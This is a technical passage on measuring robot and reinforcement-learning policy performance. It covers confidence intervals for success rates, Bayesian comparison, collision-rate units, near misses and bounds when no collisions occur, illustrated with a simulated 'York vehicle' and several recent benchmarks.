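Imrie and colleagues plan to move their example to a physical robot. Physical trials are slower, and Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Binary Success* that tests of robot arms often consist of only 10 to 60 trials. With a physical robot, testers also can no longer reproduce a starting position exactly or rely on a program to score the outcome.

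Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend writing detailed success criteria before the first trial. Three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate with the cup and then tip it over on the table. Two called the trial a failure and one a success. Under a criterion that required the robot to put the cup back without tipping it over, the trial would have been a clear failure. They also suggest that the behaviour's designer write the criteria and someone else do the scoring, since a second person is more likely to notice what the wording leaves out.

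Kress-Gazit and colleagues advise testers comparing policies to alternate them within one session and hide from the scorer which one is running. In a strict version described in *Mulligan* (2026), the operator sets out the objects, and every policy runs from that arrangement under an anonymous label. The labels change with each new arrangement, and nobody opens the list matching labels to policies until the session ends. In *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), the policies run in random order from each arrangement, so gradual changes in lighting, wear and the operator's attention also affect them about equally.

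Matching the starting arrangements makes the comparison fairer and can reveal changes in the surroundings. Testers can do this by, for example, laying a reference photograph over the live camera image. After the laboratory was reorganised, Kress-Gazit and colleagues reran the shirt-folding policy on four of the same arrangements. It had previously succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, but now it failed all 8. Two of the four arrangements had previously given ten successes out of ten. Without matched starts, the team could have blamed the failures on an unlucky set of arrangements.

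*Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) compares five policies over 420 physical trials, in 28 blocks that each fix one instruction and one layout. The researchers dropped five other blocks, which began with a lid on a mat, because they could not reproduce the layouts reliably. They did this before scoring, so the results could not influence the decision, but the success rates don't cover that starting position. The analysis is by block, so the three trials each policy ran in a block don't count as three independent results.

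In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators at several institutions choose their own scenes and tasks instead of using standard ones. They run two policies in each without knowing which is which, and combine many such comparisons into a ranking. This covers far more variety than a single laboratory can, but a ranking doesn't give the rate under stated conditions that a safety requirement needs.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues also ask for counts alongside percentages, because a rate of 65% is much less reliable after 20 trials than after 2,000. In Abuelsamen's survey, 19 of the 89 papers that report experiments on a real robot never give the number of trials.

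### The separate verification plan

Hiding the test plan from the agent's developers also protects the test. In AMLAS-RL, the developers don't see the verification team's plan while they develop the policy. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), the procedure's predecessor for other kinds of machine learning, explains that developers who know a test case can find a model that handles that case but still fails on similar ones. If the York developers had known about the targeted trials, they could have trained the vehicle on those starts. It might then have passed without getting better at, for example, approaching the obstacle at speed.

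When layouts are random, the main benefit of running new trials is a fresh sample. AMLAS-RL lets developers train several policies and keep the one with the best internal results, which are then likely to be partly luck. Suppose ten policies each had a true success rate of 58%, and the developers tested each on its own 1,000 random layouts. The best observed rate would average about 60.4%, enough to meet SR1. A new set of trials on the chosen policy would average 58%.

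The plan stays hidden only until the developers learn the results. The York developers now know that their vehicle performs poorly near the obstacle, and they should use this to improve the policy. The next verification will then need new seeds and some difficult situations they haven't seen.

### What a report must state

Kress-Gazit and colleagues list the information that every report of robot trials should contain, and Pham and colleagues add the simulator's collision setting. Together with the choices above, another team would need:

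- the exact version of the frozen policy, and whether it samples its actions
- the simulator and its version, the length of a time step, and what happens after contact
- the rule for drawing start states, how it relates to the training starts, and the seeds
- the time limit, every end condition, and the criteria for success and collision
- the number of layouts, the number of trials on each, and any trials left out, with the reason
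- the count of each outcome as well as the percentage
- for physical trials, the dates, the order in which the policies ran, and whether the scorer knew which was running

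## Success counts and their uncertainty

A confidence interval turns a count, such as the York vehicle's 602 successes in 1,000 trials, into a range for the true success rate. Three of the four common formulas agree to within a tenth of a percentage point for that count, but the formulas differ widely for 9 successes in 10 trials. Researchers also disagree about what a 95% interval has to guarantee.

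### The binomial model

If the simulator adds no randomness of its own, the only random part of each York trial is the layout the software draws. Before the draw, every trial has the same probability p of success. This p is the share of possible layouts on which the vehicle succeeds, weighted by how often the software produces each one. This holds even if some layouts are much harder than others, as long as the software draws a new layout for each trial.

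If the trials are independent, any particular sequence with s successes and n − s failures has probability pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ. Many different sequences contain s successes, and adding up their probabilities gives the binomial distribution of the count S:

$$P(S = s) = \binom{n}{s}\,p^{s}(1-p)^{n-s}$$

The first factor is the number of ways to place s successes among n trials. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the variance of one trial is p(1 − p). Variances of independent trials add up, so the count has variance np(1 − p), and the observed rate p̂ = S/n has the standard error

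$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If an agent's true success probability is 0.6, the standard error of its measured success rate over 1,000 trials is about 1.5 percentage points. Roughly two in three batches of 1,000 trials would then show a success rate between 58.5% and 61.5%.

The model fails if trials are correlated because they share layouts, or if testers stop as soon as the result looks good. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying policies that testers can run but not inspect, keeps trials independent by drawing a new start state and new disturbances for each one.

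### Four intervals for 602 successes

The textbook formula is the Wald interval:

$$\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96 \text{ for 95\% confidence}$$

The Wald interval treats the binomial distribution as a bell curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. It also uses the observed success rate to estimate the standard error, because the true rate is unknown. With few trials, that estimate can be badly wrong. If all ten trials succeed, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 100%, as *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out in its advice on testing agents that operate computers.

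The Wilson interval keeps the bell curve but drops the second step. It considers each possible value of p in turn, calculates the standard error that this p would produce, and keeps p if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors:

$$|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

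The centre of the 95% Wilson interval is the success rate that testers would get by adding about 1.92 successes and 1.92 failures to their results. This pulls the interval towards 50%, strongly after 10 trials but hardly at all after 1,000. The related Agresti-Coull interval, which *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025) describes, adds the same imaginary trials and then applies the Wald formula.

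The Clopper-Pearson interval does without the bell curve and uses the binomial distribution itself. Its lower limit is the value of p at which a count of s or more would have a probability of only 2.5%, and its upper limit is the value at which a count of s or fewer would:

$$\sum_{j=s}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p_L^{\,j}(1-p_L)^{n-j} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{j=0}^{s}\binom{n}{j}p_U^{\,j}(1-p_U)^{n-j} = 0.025$$

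If no trial succeeds, the lower limit is 0, and if every trial succeeds, the upper limit is 1. Software solves the equations for the limits using the Beta distribution, which is defined from 0 to 1. The lower limit is the 2.5% quantile of Beta(s, n − s + 1), and the upper limit is the 97.5% quantile of Beta(s + 1, n − s).

The Okamoto bound, also known as the Hoeffding bound, is the crudest of the four but the easiest to calculate by hand. Okamoto proved in 1959 that the observed rate exceeds the true rate by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2nε²). The usual proof bounds the average of an exponential function of the error. For any positive number t, each trial multiplies that average by at most e^(t²/8), whatever p is, so the probability is at most e^(−tnε + nt²/8). Choosing t = 4ε makes this as small as possible and gives Okamoto's result. The same limit applies to errors in the other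 direction. If the total chance of an error that large must not exceed δ, then 2e^(−2nε²) ≤ δ, or

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For 1,000 trials and δ = 0.05, the margin ε is 4.3 percentage points on each side. The calculation does not use the success rate p, so the margin is the same for every value of p.

| Method | 95% interval for 602 in 1,000 | Width (points) |
|---|---|---|
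| Wald | 57.17% to 63.23% | 6.07 |
| Wilson | 57.13% to 63.19% | 6.06 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 57.09% to 63.25% | 6.16 |
| Okamoto | 55.91% to 64.49% | 8.59 |

All four intervals extend at least about three percentage points below the required 60%. When only a lower limit matters, testers can put the whole 5% chance of error on that side, which gives a one-sided Clopper-Pearson lower bound of 57.6% for the York count.

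The agent succeeded in 304 of 500 general verification trials, which gives a 95% Clopper-Pearson confidence interval of 56.4% to 65.1% for its success rate. In the targeted trials, which started close to the obstacle, it succeeded in 144 of 250, giving an interval of 51.2% to 63.8%.

### Coverage

The coverage of a method is the share of repeated tests in which its interval contains the true rate p. It depends on p and the number of trials n, and the binomial distribution gives its exact value. If a policy's true success rate is 95%, a test of ten trials has a 60% chance of ten successes, in which case the Wald interval has zero width and misses the true rate. The interval also misses in the rare tests with six or fewer successes, so its coverage is 40%. The table also gives the coverage of the other methods and the average over all values of p from 0 to 1, weighted equally.

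| Method, ten trials | Coverage at p = 0.95 | Average coverage over all p |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 40% | 77% |
| Wilson | 91% | 95% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 99% | 98% |
| Okamoto | over 99.9% | over 99% |

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, use the stricter standard, calling a method sound only if its coverage reaches the stated confidence for every p. They study programs that estimate probabilities from many random runs of a model, which is statistically the same task as testing a frozen policy. The Wald, Wilson, Agresti-Coull, arcsine and logit intervals all fail this standard. The Wilson interval with a continuity correction, which allows for counts being whole numbers, comes closer, but its coverage is still too low at high confidence levels when p is near 0 or 1.

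Clopper-Pearson and Okamoto intervals both contain the true success probability p at least 95% of the time. *Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) gives a short proof for Clopper-Pearson. The lower limit can exceed p only if the success count is so high that, under p, a count at least that high has a probability below 2.5%. All such counts together have a probability below 2.5%. The same argument applies to the upper limit, so the interval misses p at most 5% of the time. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) explains that statisticians call the method "exact" because this guarantee holds at every sample size. The actual coverage is usually above 95%, because counts are whole numbers and the two tails rarely come to exactly 2.5% each.

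Of the two sound methods, Budde and colleagues recommend Clopper-Pearson and advise against Okamoto for estimating probabilities. To guarantee a margin of one percentage point either way at 95% confidence, Okamoto requires 18,445 trials. Clopper-Pearson requires at most 9,701, when about half the trials succeed, and fewer when nearly all or nearly none do. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the Clopper-Pearson interval always lies inside the Okamoto one, so Okamoto's only advantage is a simpler formula. Two other sound methods, one by Blyth, Still and Casella and one by Wang, give even shorter intervals but take far more computation. Of the eight existing specialist tools Budde and colleagues found that accept a fixed number of runs, three use an unsound method by default and three use Okamoto.

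### Why many robotics papers use Wilson

Wilson intervals are nevertheless common in recent robotics papers. *VoLo* (2026), which compares robot systems over 42 physical trials each, uses them because the Wald formula is unreliable when successes are few. It cites a system that succeeded in 6 of 42 trials (14.3%) as breaking the rule of thumb that np̂(1 − p̂) should be at least 5. The product is 5.1, so the system narrowly passes, but the concern is justified because the Wilson interval (6.7% to 27.8%) is about three percentage points higher at each end than the Wald interval (3.7% to 24.9%).

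*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* goes further and recommends the Wilson interval for as few as three trials, even with rates near 0 or 1, because its coverage stays close to the stated level. This is true on average, but coverage can be much lower at particular success rates. With three trials and a true success rate of 94%, the interval contains the true rate only 83% of the time. More trials move this dip closer to 100% but don't remove it. With 1,000 trials, coverage is still only about 84% at a success rate of 99.983%.

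The two groups mostly agree on the mathematics. Someone who reports hundreds of success rates across many kinds of tasks can be content if about 95% of the intervals contain the true rate. That average doesn't help a tester with one policy, because coverage may be poor at that policy's true rate.

The guarantee matters even more when a conclusion depends on several intervals at once. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) estimates many probabilities of sensor errors and needs every interval to contain its true value. If each interval misses its true value with probability at most α, the chance that at least one of m intervals misses is at most mα. This bound holds only if α is a true upper limit for every interval, so the paper uses Clopper-Pearson intervals, although they are wider. For the York vehicle's three requirements, separate 95% intervals could have up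 to a 15% chance of at least one miss, while 98.3% intervals would keep that chance to about 5%.

For a safety requirement, Clopper-Pearson seems the better default. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also calls it a safe default for yes-or-no outcomes. In small tests, its interval can be noticeably wider than Wilson's. For 6 successes in 10 trials, Clopper-Pearson gives 26% to 88% and Wilson gives 31% to 83%. At the York sample size, the Clopper-Pearson interval is wider by only a tenth of a point. The choice barely matters for the York vehicle's success rate, because with 1,000 trials and a true rate near 60%, Wilson's coverage stays within about half a point of 95%.

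### The Bayesian alternative

A 95% confidence interval doesn't give a 95% probability that the true rate lies between 57.1% and 63.2%. The 95% describes how often the method succeeds over many tests. Testers who want a probability for the rate itself need Bayesian analysis, which starts from a prior, a distribution describing what they believed about p before the test. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed count. If the prior treats all values of p as equally likely, the result, called the posterior, is

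$$p \mid s \ \sim\ \text{Beta}(s+1,\ n-s+1)$$

with mean (s + 1)/(n + 2). For the York count this is Beta(603, 399). Its middle 95% runs from 57.13% to 63.19%, which matches the Wilson interval to two decimals. The match is less surprising than it looks, because intervals built this way have an average coverage over all p of exactly 95%, and Wilson's average is close to that too.

Under the uniform prior, the posterior gives a probability of about 55% that the York vehicle's true success rate is at least 60%.

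Bayesian analysis also makes it easy to compare policies, because it gives the probability that one is better than another. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two policies that flip and serve a pancake. Policy A succeeded in 15 of 18 trials and policy B in 11 of 17. With uniform priors, they calculated a probability of 0.11 that B is the better policy. They then varied the number of trials while keeping the success rates roughly the same. The probability that B is better would be 0.28 if A had succeeded in 5 of 6 trials and B in 6 of 9, and below 0.0001 if A had succeeded in 150 of 180 and B in 110 of 170.

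The objection to Bayesian analysis is that the prior affects the answer, and the effect can be large when the sample is small. Suppose earlier versions of a policy succeeded about 80% of the time, so the testers expect the same of the new one. If they give this belief the weight of 20 trials, their prior is Beta(16, 4).

| Result | Posterior mean, uniform prior | Posterior mean, Beta(16, 4) prior |
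|---|---|---|
| 6 in 10 | 58.3% | 73.3% |
| 602 in 1,000 | 60.2% | 60.6% |

The optimistic testers observed a 60% success rate in ten trials but still expect a rate well above that. After 1,000 trials, the prior hardly matters.

If the York verification team had used the developers' results as its prior, its estimate would have been more precise but no longer independent. Beta(603, 399) combined with 304 successes in 500 trials gives Beta(907, 595), with a mean of 60.4% and a narrower interval than either batch alone. Any luck in the developers' choice of policy would also carry over into the verifiers' conclusion. For a safety claim, it seems safer to start from a uniform or pessimistic prior and to report the raw count next to the posterior, so that a reader who doubts the prior can substitute another.

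### Precision and the number of trials

The standard error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many trials. The table shows Wilson intervals for two observed success rates and the Okamoto margin for comparison. A success rate of exactly 95% is impossible with 10 or 50 trials, so those two entries come from putting 0.95 into the formula.

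| Trials | 60% observed | 95% observed | Okamoto margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31.3% to 83.2% | 65.5% to 99.5% | ±42.9 |
| 50 | 46.2% to 72.4% | 85.1% to 98.4% | ±19.2 |
| 100 | 50.2% to 69.1% | 88.8% to 97.8% | ±13.6 |
| 500 | 55.6% to 64.2% | 92.7% to 96.6% | ±6.1 |
| 1,000 | 56.9% to 63.0% | 93.5% to 96.2% | ±4.3 |
| 5,000 | 58.6% to 61.3% | 94.4% to 95.6% | ±1.9 |

Rates near 100% are easier to estimate to a given absolute margin, because p(1 − p) is 0.24 at 60% but only 0.0475 at 95%. A margin of ±1 percentage point takes about 9,200 trials at 60% and about 1,800 at 95%. Okamoto's bound does not depend on p, so at 95% with 5,000 trials its margin is three times as wide as necessary.

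Yang and colleagues give similar figures for their RoboLab benchmark, which runs each policy ten times on each of 120 tasks. With 10 trials, they put the 95% margin for a single task at about 30 points either way near a 50% success rate and 19 points near 90%. With 100 trials, the margins fall to about 10 and 6 points. These margins come from the Wald formula, which can give impossible limits, such as an upper limit of 109% for 9 successes in 10 trials. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which lists the Wilson interval for every possible count out of ten, gives 60% to 98% for the same result. Yang and colleagues advise treating the result for one task as a coarse indication and relying on the total over all tasks, which is much more precise.

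Reporting a Wilson interval as the observed success rate plus or minus a single figure misplaces the interval slightly, because it usually isn't centered on that rate. *Embedding Morphology into Transformers for Cross-Robot Policy Learning* (2026) runs 300 trials per condition and reports each success rate plus or minus half the width of its Wilson interval. For an observed 95%, this would give 92.5% to 97.5%, but the actual interval is 91.9% to 96.9%. Reporting both ends of the interval avoids the error.

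A few dozen trials on a physical robot can separate policies only if their success rates differ greatly. *UniW(A)M* (2026) reports 20 trials per task, so one extra success raises the rate by five points, and the paper warns against ranking methods on small differences. For observed rates of 60% and 70% over 20 trials, the Wilson intervals are 39% to 78% and 48% to 85%, which overlap widely. In *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested a robot assembling a gear 30 times with each of four policies. Their own policy succeeded 25 times (interval 66% to 93%), and the next best succeeded 11 times (22% to 55%). These intervals do not overlap, so 30 trials were enough to separate the two policies.

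The interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling trials of one policy under one set of conditions, however narrow it is. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) states that its Wilson intervals leave out the variation between random seeds and the bias from choosing the best saved version of a policy. Estimating how much training runs vary requires more training runs. *LLMs as MDP Designers* tests a system that writes the training set-up for a robot policy, and each of its ten trials generates a new set-up and trains on it. Six of the ten trials succeeded, and the interval of 31% to 83% therefore describes how often the whole procedure works, whereas the York interval describes a single policy.

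## Collision rates

The York vehicle's trials end on contact, so its collision rate is the share of trials with a collision. In many other tests, the trial continues after contact, so testers can count trials with a collision, separate collisions, or steps spent in contact, and divide by the number of trials, steps, kilometres or hours. The choice of measure can change which of two policies has the lower collision rate.

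### Units of collision rate

Suppose two invented policies each drive a robot for ten trials of 200 steps, at one step per second. Policy A covers 600 metres in total and policy B covers 2,000 metres. The log gives the length of every contact:

| Policy | Trials with contact | Length of each contact, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 5, 9 | 60; 45; 15 |
| B | 1, 3, 4, 6, 8 | 1, 1; 1; 2, 1, 1; 2; 1 |

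A collision step is a step on which the robot touches something, and a collision event is an unbroken run of collision steps. Pham and colleagues use these definitions in their VLN-SAFE benchmark. The log gives the following rates:

| Rate | Policy A | Policy B | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with any collision | 3 / 10 = 30% | 5 / 10 = 50% | A |
| Collision events per trial | 3 / 10 = 0.3 | 8 / 10 = 0.8 | A |
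| Collision steps per step taken | 120 / 2,000 = 6% | 10 / 2,000 = 0.5% | B |
| Collision events per kilometre | 3 / 0.6 = 5 | 8 / 2 = 4 | B |
| Collision events per hour | 5.4 | 14.4 | A |

Policy A seldom hits anything, but when it does, it keeps pushing against the object. Policy B often brushes against objects but moves on at once. Policy B has more collisions per hour than Policy A but fewer per kilometre, because it drives more than three times as far.

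Two agents in VLN-SAFE rank in opposite order depending on whether collisions are counted as steps or events. With the simulator set to block an agent on contact, CMA averaged 299.8 collision steps per trial and StreamVLN 201.5, but CMA had only 3.63 collision events per trial, against 46.78 for StreamVLN. An average contact therefore lasted about 83 steps for CMA and 4 for StreamVLN. When Pham and colleagues added their guard, which vetoes risky forward steps, CMA's collision steps fell to 6.3 per trial while its events rose to 5.78, because the guard broke long contacts into several short ones. Across the guarded agents, merging contacts within 12 actions of each other brought the number of events below the unguarded counts. A report that counts events should therefore state the minimum gap between contacts that it treats as separate events.

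A collision rate per step also depends on how the agent spends the rest of its time. In the York vehicle's internal trials, successful missions took about 89 steps on average, and roughly 320 missions ran for the full 250 steps until the battery was empty. The total was between 134,000 and 153,000 steps, which gives about 0.5 collisions per 1,000 steps. More than half of the steps came from missions that ran out of energy. If more missions ran out of energy and the number of collisions stayed the same, the collision rate per step would fall.

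The collision rate also depends on how trials are averaged. *IndustryNav* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in 24 simulated warehouses with moving workers and forklifts. It divides each trial's collision steps by its forward steps, then averages these ratios over the trials, which gives a short trial as much weight as a long one. If one trial has 1 collision step in 10 and another has 1 in 990, the average ratio is about 5%, but the rate over all 1,000 steps is 0.2%.

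Testers can divide collisions by either the distance driven or the progress made along the route. *RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) counted collisions on simulated city streets and divided them by the furthest point the agent reached along its route, so driving in circles did not lower the rate. The best trained policy had 1.59 collisions per trial, while a general-purpose model without training on the task had 9.16, or 5.8 times as many. Per 100 metres of progress, the rates were 2.0 and 17.8, a ratio of 8.9, because the untrained model did not get as far.

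The right unit for a collision rate depends on the harm. Counting trials with at least one collision suits the York vehicle, whose mission ends after one collision. Counting the time steps spent in collision suits damage that grows with contact time, such as scraped paint. Collisions per kilometre or per hour can be used to compare agents whose trips differ in length, or to predict collisions for a planned amount of use.

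### What counts as contact

Each of these rates also depends on the rule for deciding whether the agent has touched something. Imrie and colleagues count a collision when the York vehicle's distance to the obstacle is below 0.1, a rule that ignores the vehicle's heading and the shape of its body.

In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to reach a goal past two pillars. A collision occurs when the arm's tip is inside a pillar. The pillars have no solid body in the simulation, so the arm can pass through them, and if only the forearm did so, that would not count as a collision.

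Li and colleagues infer contact when a forward step moves the agent less than 95% of the commanded distance. This test is far more sensitive than one for near-zero movement, which misses most contacts when the agent can slide along a wall. It can still miss a light scrape, and it may flag a step that fell short for another reason. It also applies only to forward steps, so the rate leaves out collisions in which, for example, a forklift drives into a waiting robot.

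Xu and colleagues count contact at any time, including while the agent is computing its next action. They tested eight vision-language models, which take in images and text and were slow enough for pedestrians to walk into the agent while it computed. In the busiest streets, the models averaged 40.7 collisions per trial, 34.3 of them during computing time. A test that counted only collisions during the agent's movements would have reported 6.4. When Xu and colleagues paused the simulated world during computation, the average fell to 3.3. A test that pauses the world between actions will therefore miss this effect, though the effect should be much smaller for an agent like the York vehicle, because a small policy network usually needs only milliseconds per action.

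### Severity and near misses

A plain collision count weights a nudge against a cardboard box the same as knocking down a worker, so testers need to log what the agent hit, at what relative speed and, if the simulator provides it, with what force. The contacts that Pham and colleagues and Hao recorded have no force values.

Xu and colleagues report collisions by the object struck, which can reveal differences that totals hide. A policy trained by reinforcement learning on recordings of an expert had fewer collisions in total than one trained to copy the expert's actions (2.81 per trial against 5.28), but more with vehicles (0.22 against 0.12). Over 32 trials, that is about 7 vehicle collisions against 4, too few to show which policy is more likely to hit a vehicle.

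Combining all contacts into a single weighted score requires deciding how many scrapes equal one injury, which is the same difficulty as setting a collision penalty in the reward. Separate limits for each class of collision avoid this difficulty, although serious classes will usually contain few events.

Near misses are worth recording because they are more common than collisions and can show that a policy has little room for error. Hao trained one group of policies with a penalty for contact and another with an extra penalty for coming within 8 centimetres of a pillar. With pillars of the same size as in training, the first group reached the goal without contact in 92.5% of trials and the second in 94.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the average smallest distance from a pillar was 9.6 millimetres for the first group and 47.9 millimetres for the second.

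Hao then made the pillars thicker. The policies could not observe the pillars, so they followed the same paths as before, and every millimetre added to the radius reduced the clearance by a millimetre. With 5 millimetres added, the group without the extra penalty reached the goal without contact in 69.3% of trials. With 25 millimetres added, it did so in 9.5% of trials, compared with 89.4% for the group with the penalty. Anyone who had logged the smallest distance to a pillar in the original trials could have predicted this drop.

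Li and colleagues record a near miss as a warning when at least 0.5% of the valid depth readings in a region ahead of the agent are closer than its next forward movement plus 0.4 metres. They also tested A*, a conventional route planner that has a map of the warehouse. It reached every goal whether or not the workers and vehicles moved. When they moved, its collision ratio rose from 3.0% to 5.5% and its warning ratio rose from 0.3% to 10.0%. A warning is not always a mistake, since an agent may have to pass close to a shelf. The measure covers only the region ahead, so it also misses a vehicle approaching from behind.

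### Success and collisions in the same trial

A success rate and a collision rate can't show how often the agent arrived without hitting anything. For that, testers need to sort each trial by both outcomes. The 500 general verification trials of the York vehicle divide as follows:

| | No collision | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 304 | 0 |
| Did not reach the goal | 169 | 27 |

The top right cell, which counts successful trials with a collision, is empty because a collision ends the mission. If trials continue after contact, that cell can contain most of the successes. In Hao's tests, the arm could pass through a pillar and still reach its goal, so the success rate stayed near 100% even when a policy collided in 80% of trials.

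Hao therefore uses the safe success rate, the share of all trials in which the agent reaches the goal and never collides. If S stands for success and C for any collision in the trial, then

$$P(S \text{ and not } C) = P(S) - P(S \text{ and } C)$$

The last term requires a count of the trials that both succeeded and had a collision. With a success rate of 60% and a collision rate of 30%, the safe success rate could be anywhere from 30% (if every collision happened in a successful trial) to 60% (if none did). In Hao's trials, very few failures involved a collision, so subtracting the collision rate from the success rate gives nearly the right answer. In the York trials, the same subtraction would give 55.4%, but the true figure is 60.8%.

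Contact during successful trials is common. With sliding enabled, the usual simulator setting, Pham and colleagues found at least one collision step in 38.5% to 56.8% of the successful trials of six published agents. On a second set of tasks with longer routes, the two agents they tested had contact in 78.3% and 79.1% of their successful trials. When a successful trial included contact, the first contact typically came between a third and half of the way through.

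OmniNav had the highest success rate with sliding, but also the highest share of successes that involved contact. Its safe success rate was about 29%, fourth among the six agents. ETP-R1, which ranked second on success alone, had the highest safe success rate at 37.7%.

Xu and colleagues use a stricter safe success rate that also excludes trials with traffic violations or contact with hazards such as spilled oil. In the busiest streets, the eight models reached their destination in 94.1% of trials but did so safely in only 0.7% (2 of 288). Some of that gap comes from the stricter definition, so the 0.7% is not comparable with the rates from VLN-SAFE.

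A low collision rate can also be misleading, because an agent that stays still rarely hits anything. In one of Li and colleagues' warehouses, the model Gemini 3.8 Flash had a collision ratio of 1.77% but failed all four tasks. GPT-6 Astra had a ratio of 0.96% in the same warehouse and completed two of the four, though four tasks are too few to rank the models. The ratio is defined as zero when an agent takes no forward steps, so an agent that only turns on the spot gets a perfect score.

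A safe success rate would expose such an agent, but it shouldn't replace the full table, because it counts a failure without contact the same as a failure in which the agent hits a person. Depending on the agent, successful trials in VLN-SAFE contained only 1.2% to 42.1% of all collision steps, so a collision rate per step there mostly describes failed trials.

### When no collision occurs

A test with no collisions does not show that the collision rate is zero. Suppose the true chance of a collision is p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing none in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

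$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If an agent completes n independent trials without a collision, the one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound on its collision probability per trial is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, 0.05^(1/n) is approximately e^(−3/n), which is close to 1 − 3/n for large n. The bound is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 trials without a collision, the exact bound is 2.95% and the approximation gives 3%.

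Solving for n gives the number of collision-free trials that testers need to support a given limit:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Limit on the chance of a collision | Collision-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Making the limit on the collision rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials, unless testers use methods that concentrate on dangerous situations. One collision in 299 trials raises the upper bound on the rate from 1% to about 1.6%. With one collision, testers need 473 trials in total to support the 1% limit.

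In *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to choose control settings for a simulated quadcopter that has to reach a point and hover there. The trained policy completed 40 trials without an unsafe ending, meaning a broken limit on attitude, position or speed rather than a collision. The 95% upper bound on the rate of unsafe endings is 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or 7.2%, so on the trials alone, up to about one flight in 14 could still end unsafely.

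Tsai and colleagues base their safety claim on the controller's design. The agent can choose only from a list of settings, and they argue mathematically that each one keeps the quadcopter's error within a safe region. If that argument holds in practice, the chance of the error leaving the region is zero, and 40 trials only check for mistakes.

The trials probably matter more than that, because the printed proof treats each setting separately, and switching between settings that are stable on their own can make some systems unstable. A comparison policy that chose settings at random, switching about 987 times per trial, also had no unsafe endings in 40 trials. This is useful evidence about switching, but it has the same 7.2% bound. Tsai and colleagues also report the trained policy's largest pitch angle, about 18 degrees, which gives some idea of the safety margin, unlike a count of zero unsafe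 endings.

### Collisions over distance

The binomial model needs separate trials, which a vehicle in continuous use does not have. For collisions per kilometre or per hour, the usual choice is the Poisson model. Divide a distance L into n short pieces, and let λ be the expected number of collisions per unit of distance. Each piece then has a collision with probability of about λL/n. As the pieces become shorter, the chance that none has a collision, (1 − λL/n)ⁿ, approaches e^(−λL). The chance of exactly k collisions approaches

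$$P(K=k) = \frac{(\lambda L)^k e^{-\lambda L}}{k!}$$

The model assumes that the rate stays constant and that one collision does not make another more likely. With no collisions over distance L, setting e^(−λL) to 0.05 gives an upper bound on λ of about 3/L, which is again the rule of three. The bound is 4.74/L with one collision and 10.5/L with five.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are no worse than human drivers. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to cover 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death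 rate to within 20% with 95% confidence would require about 96 deaths, because the standard error of a Poisson count is its square root. At the human rate, the cars would drive about 8.8 billion miles before that many deaths occurred.

Simulated collisions are often frequent enough that their rate can be measured over a short distance. Xu and colleagues' best policy had 2.0 collisions per 100 metres, or about 32 per mile, although a bump in a crowded simulated street is hardly comparable to a road death. The greater problem at such rates is that collisions are concentrated in some trials. With sliding, StreamVLN averaged 5.98 collision events per trial in VLN-SAFE. If these followed a Poisson distribution with the same mean in every trial, only about 0.25% of trials would be free of contact. In fact, at least 34.4% were, counting only those that also succeeded. In other trials, the agent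 hit things dozens of times.

When collisions cluster, Poisson bounds are too narrow. Testers can instead calculate the uncertainty from how much the number of collisions varies between trials.

### The York vehicle's collision figures

Each York trial can have at most one collision and uses a separately drawn layout or start, so the binomial model fits. SR3 limits the chance of a collision to 10%, so the table gives one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bounds.

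| Test | Collisions | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 75 or 76 in 1,000 | 7.5% or 7.6% | 9.0% or 9.1% |
| General verification | 27 in 500 | 5.4% | 7.4% |
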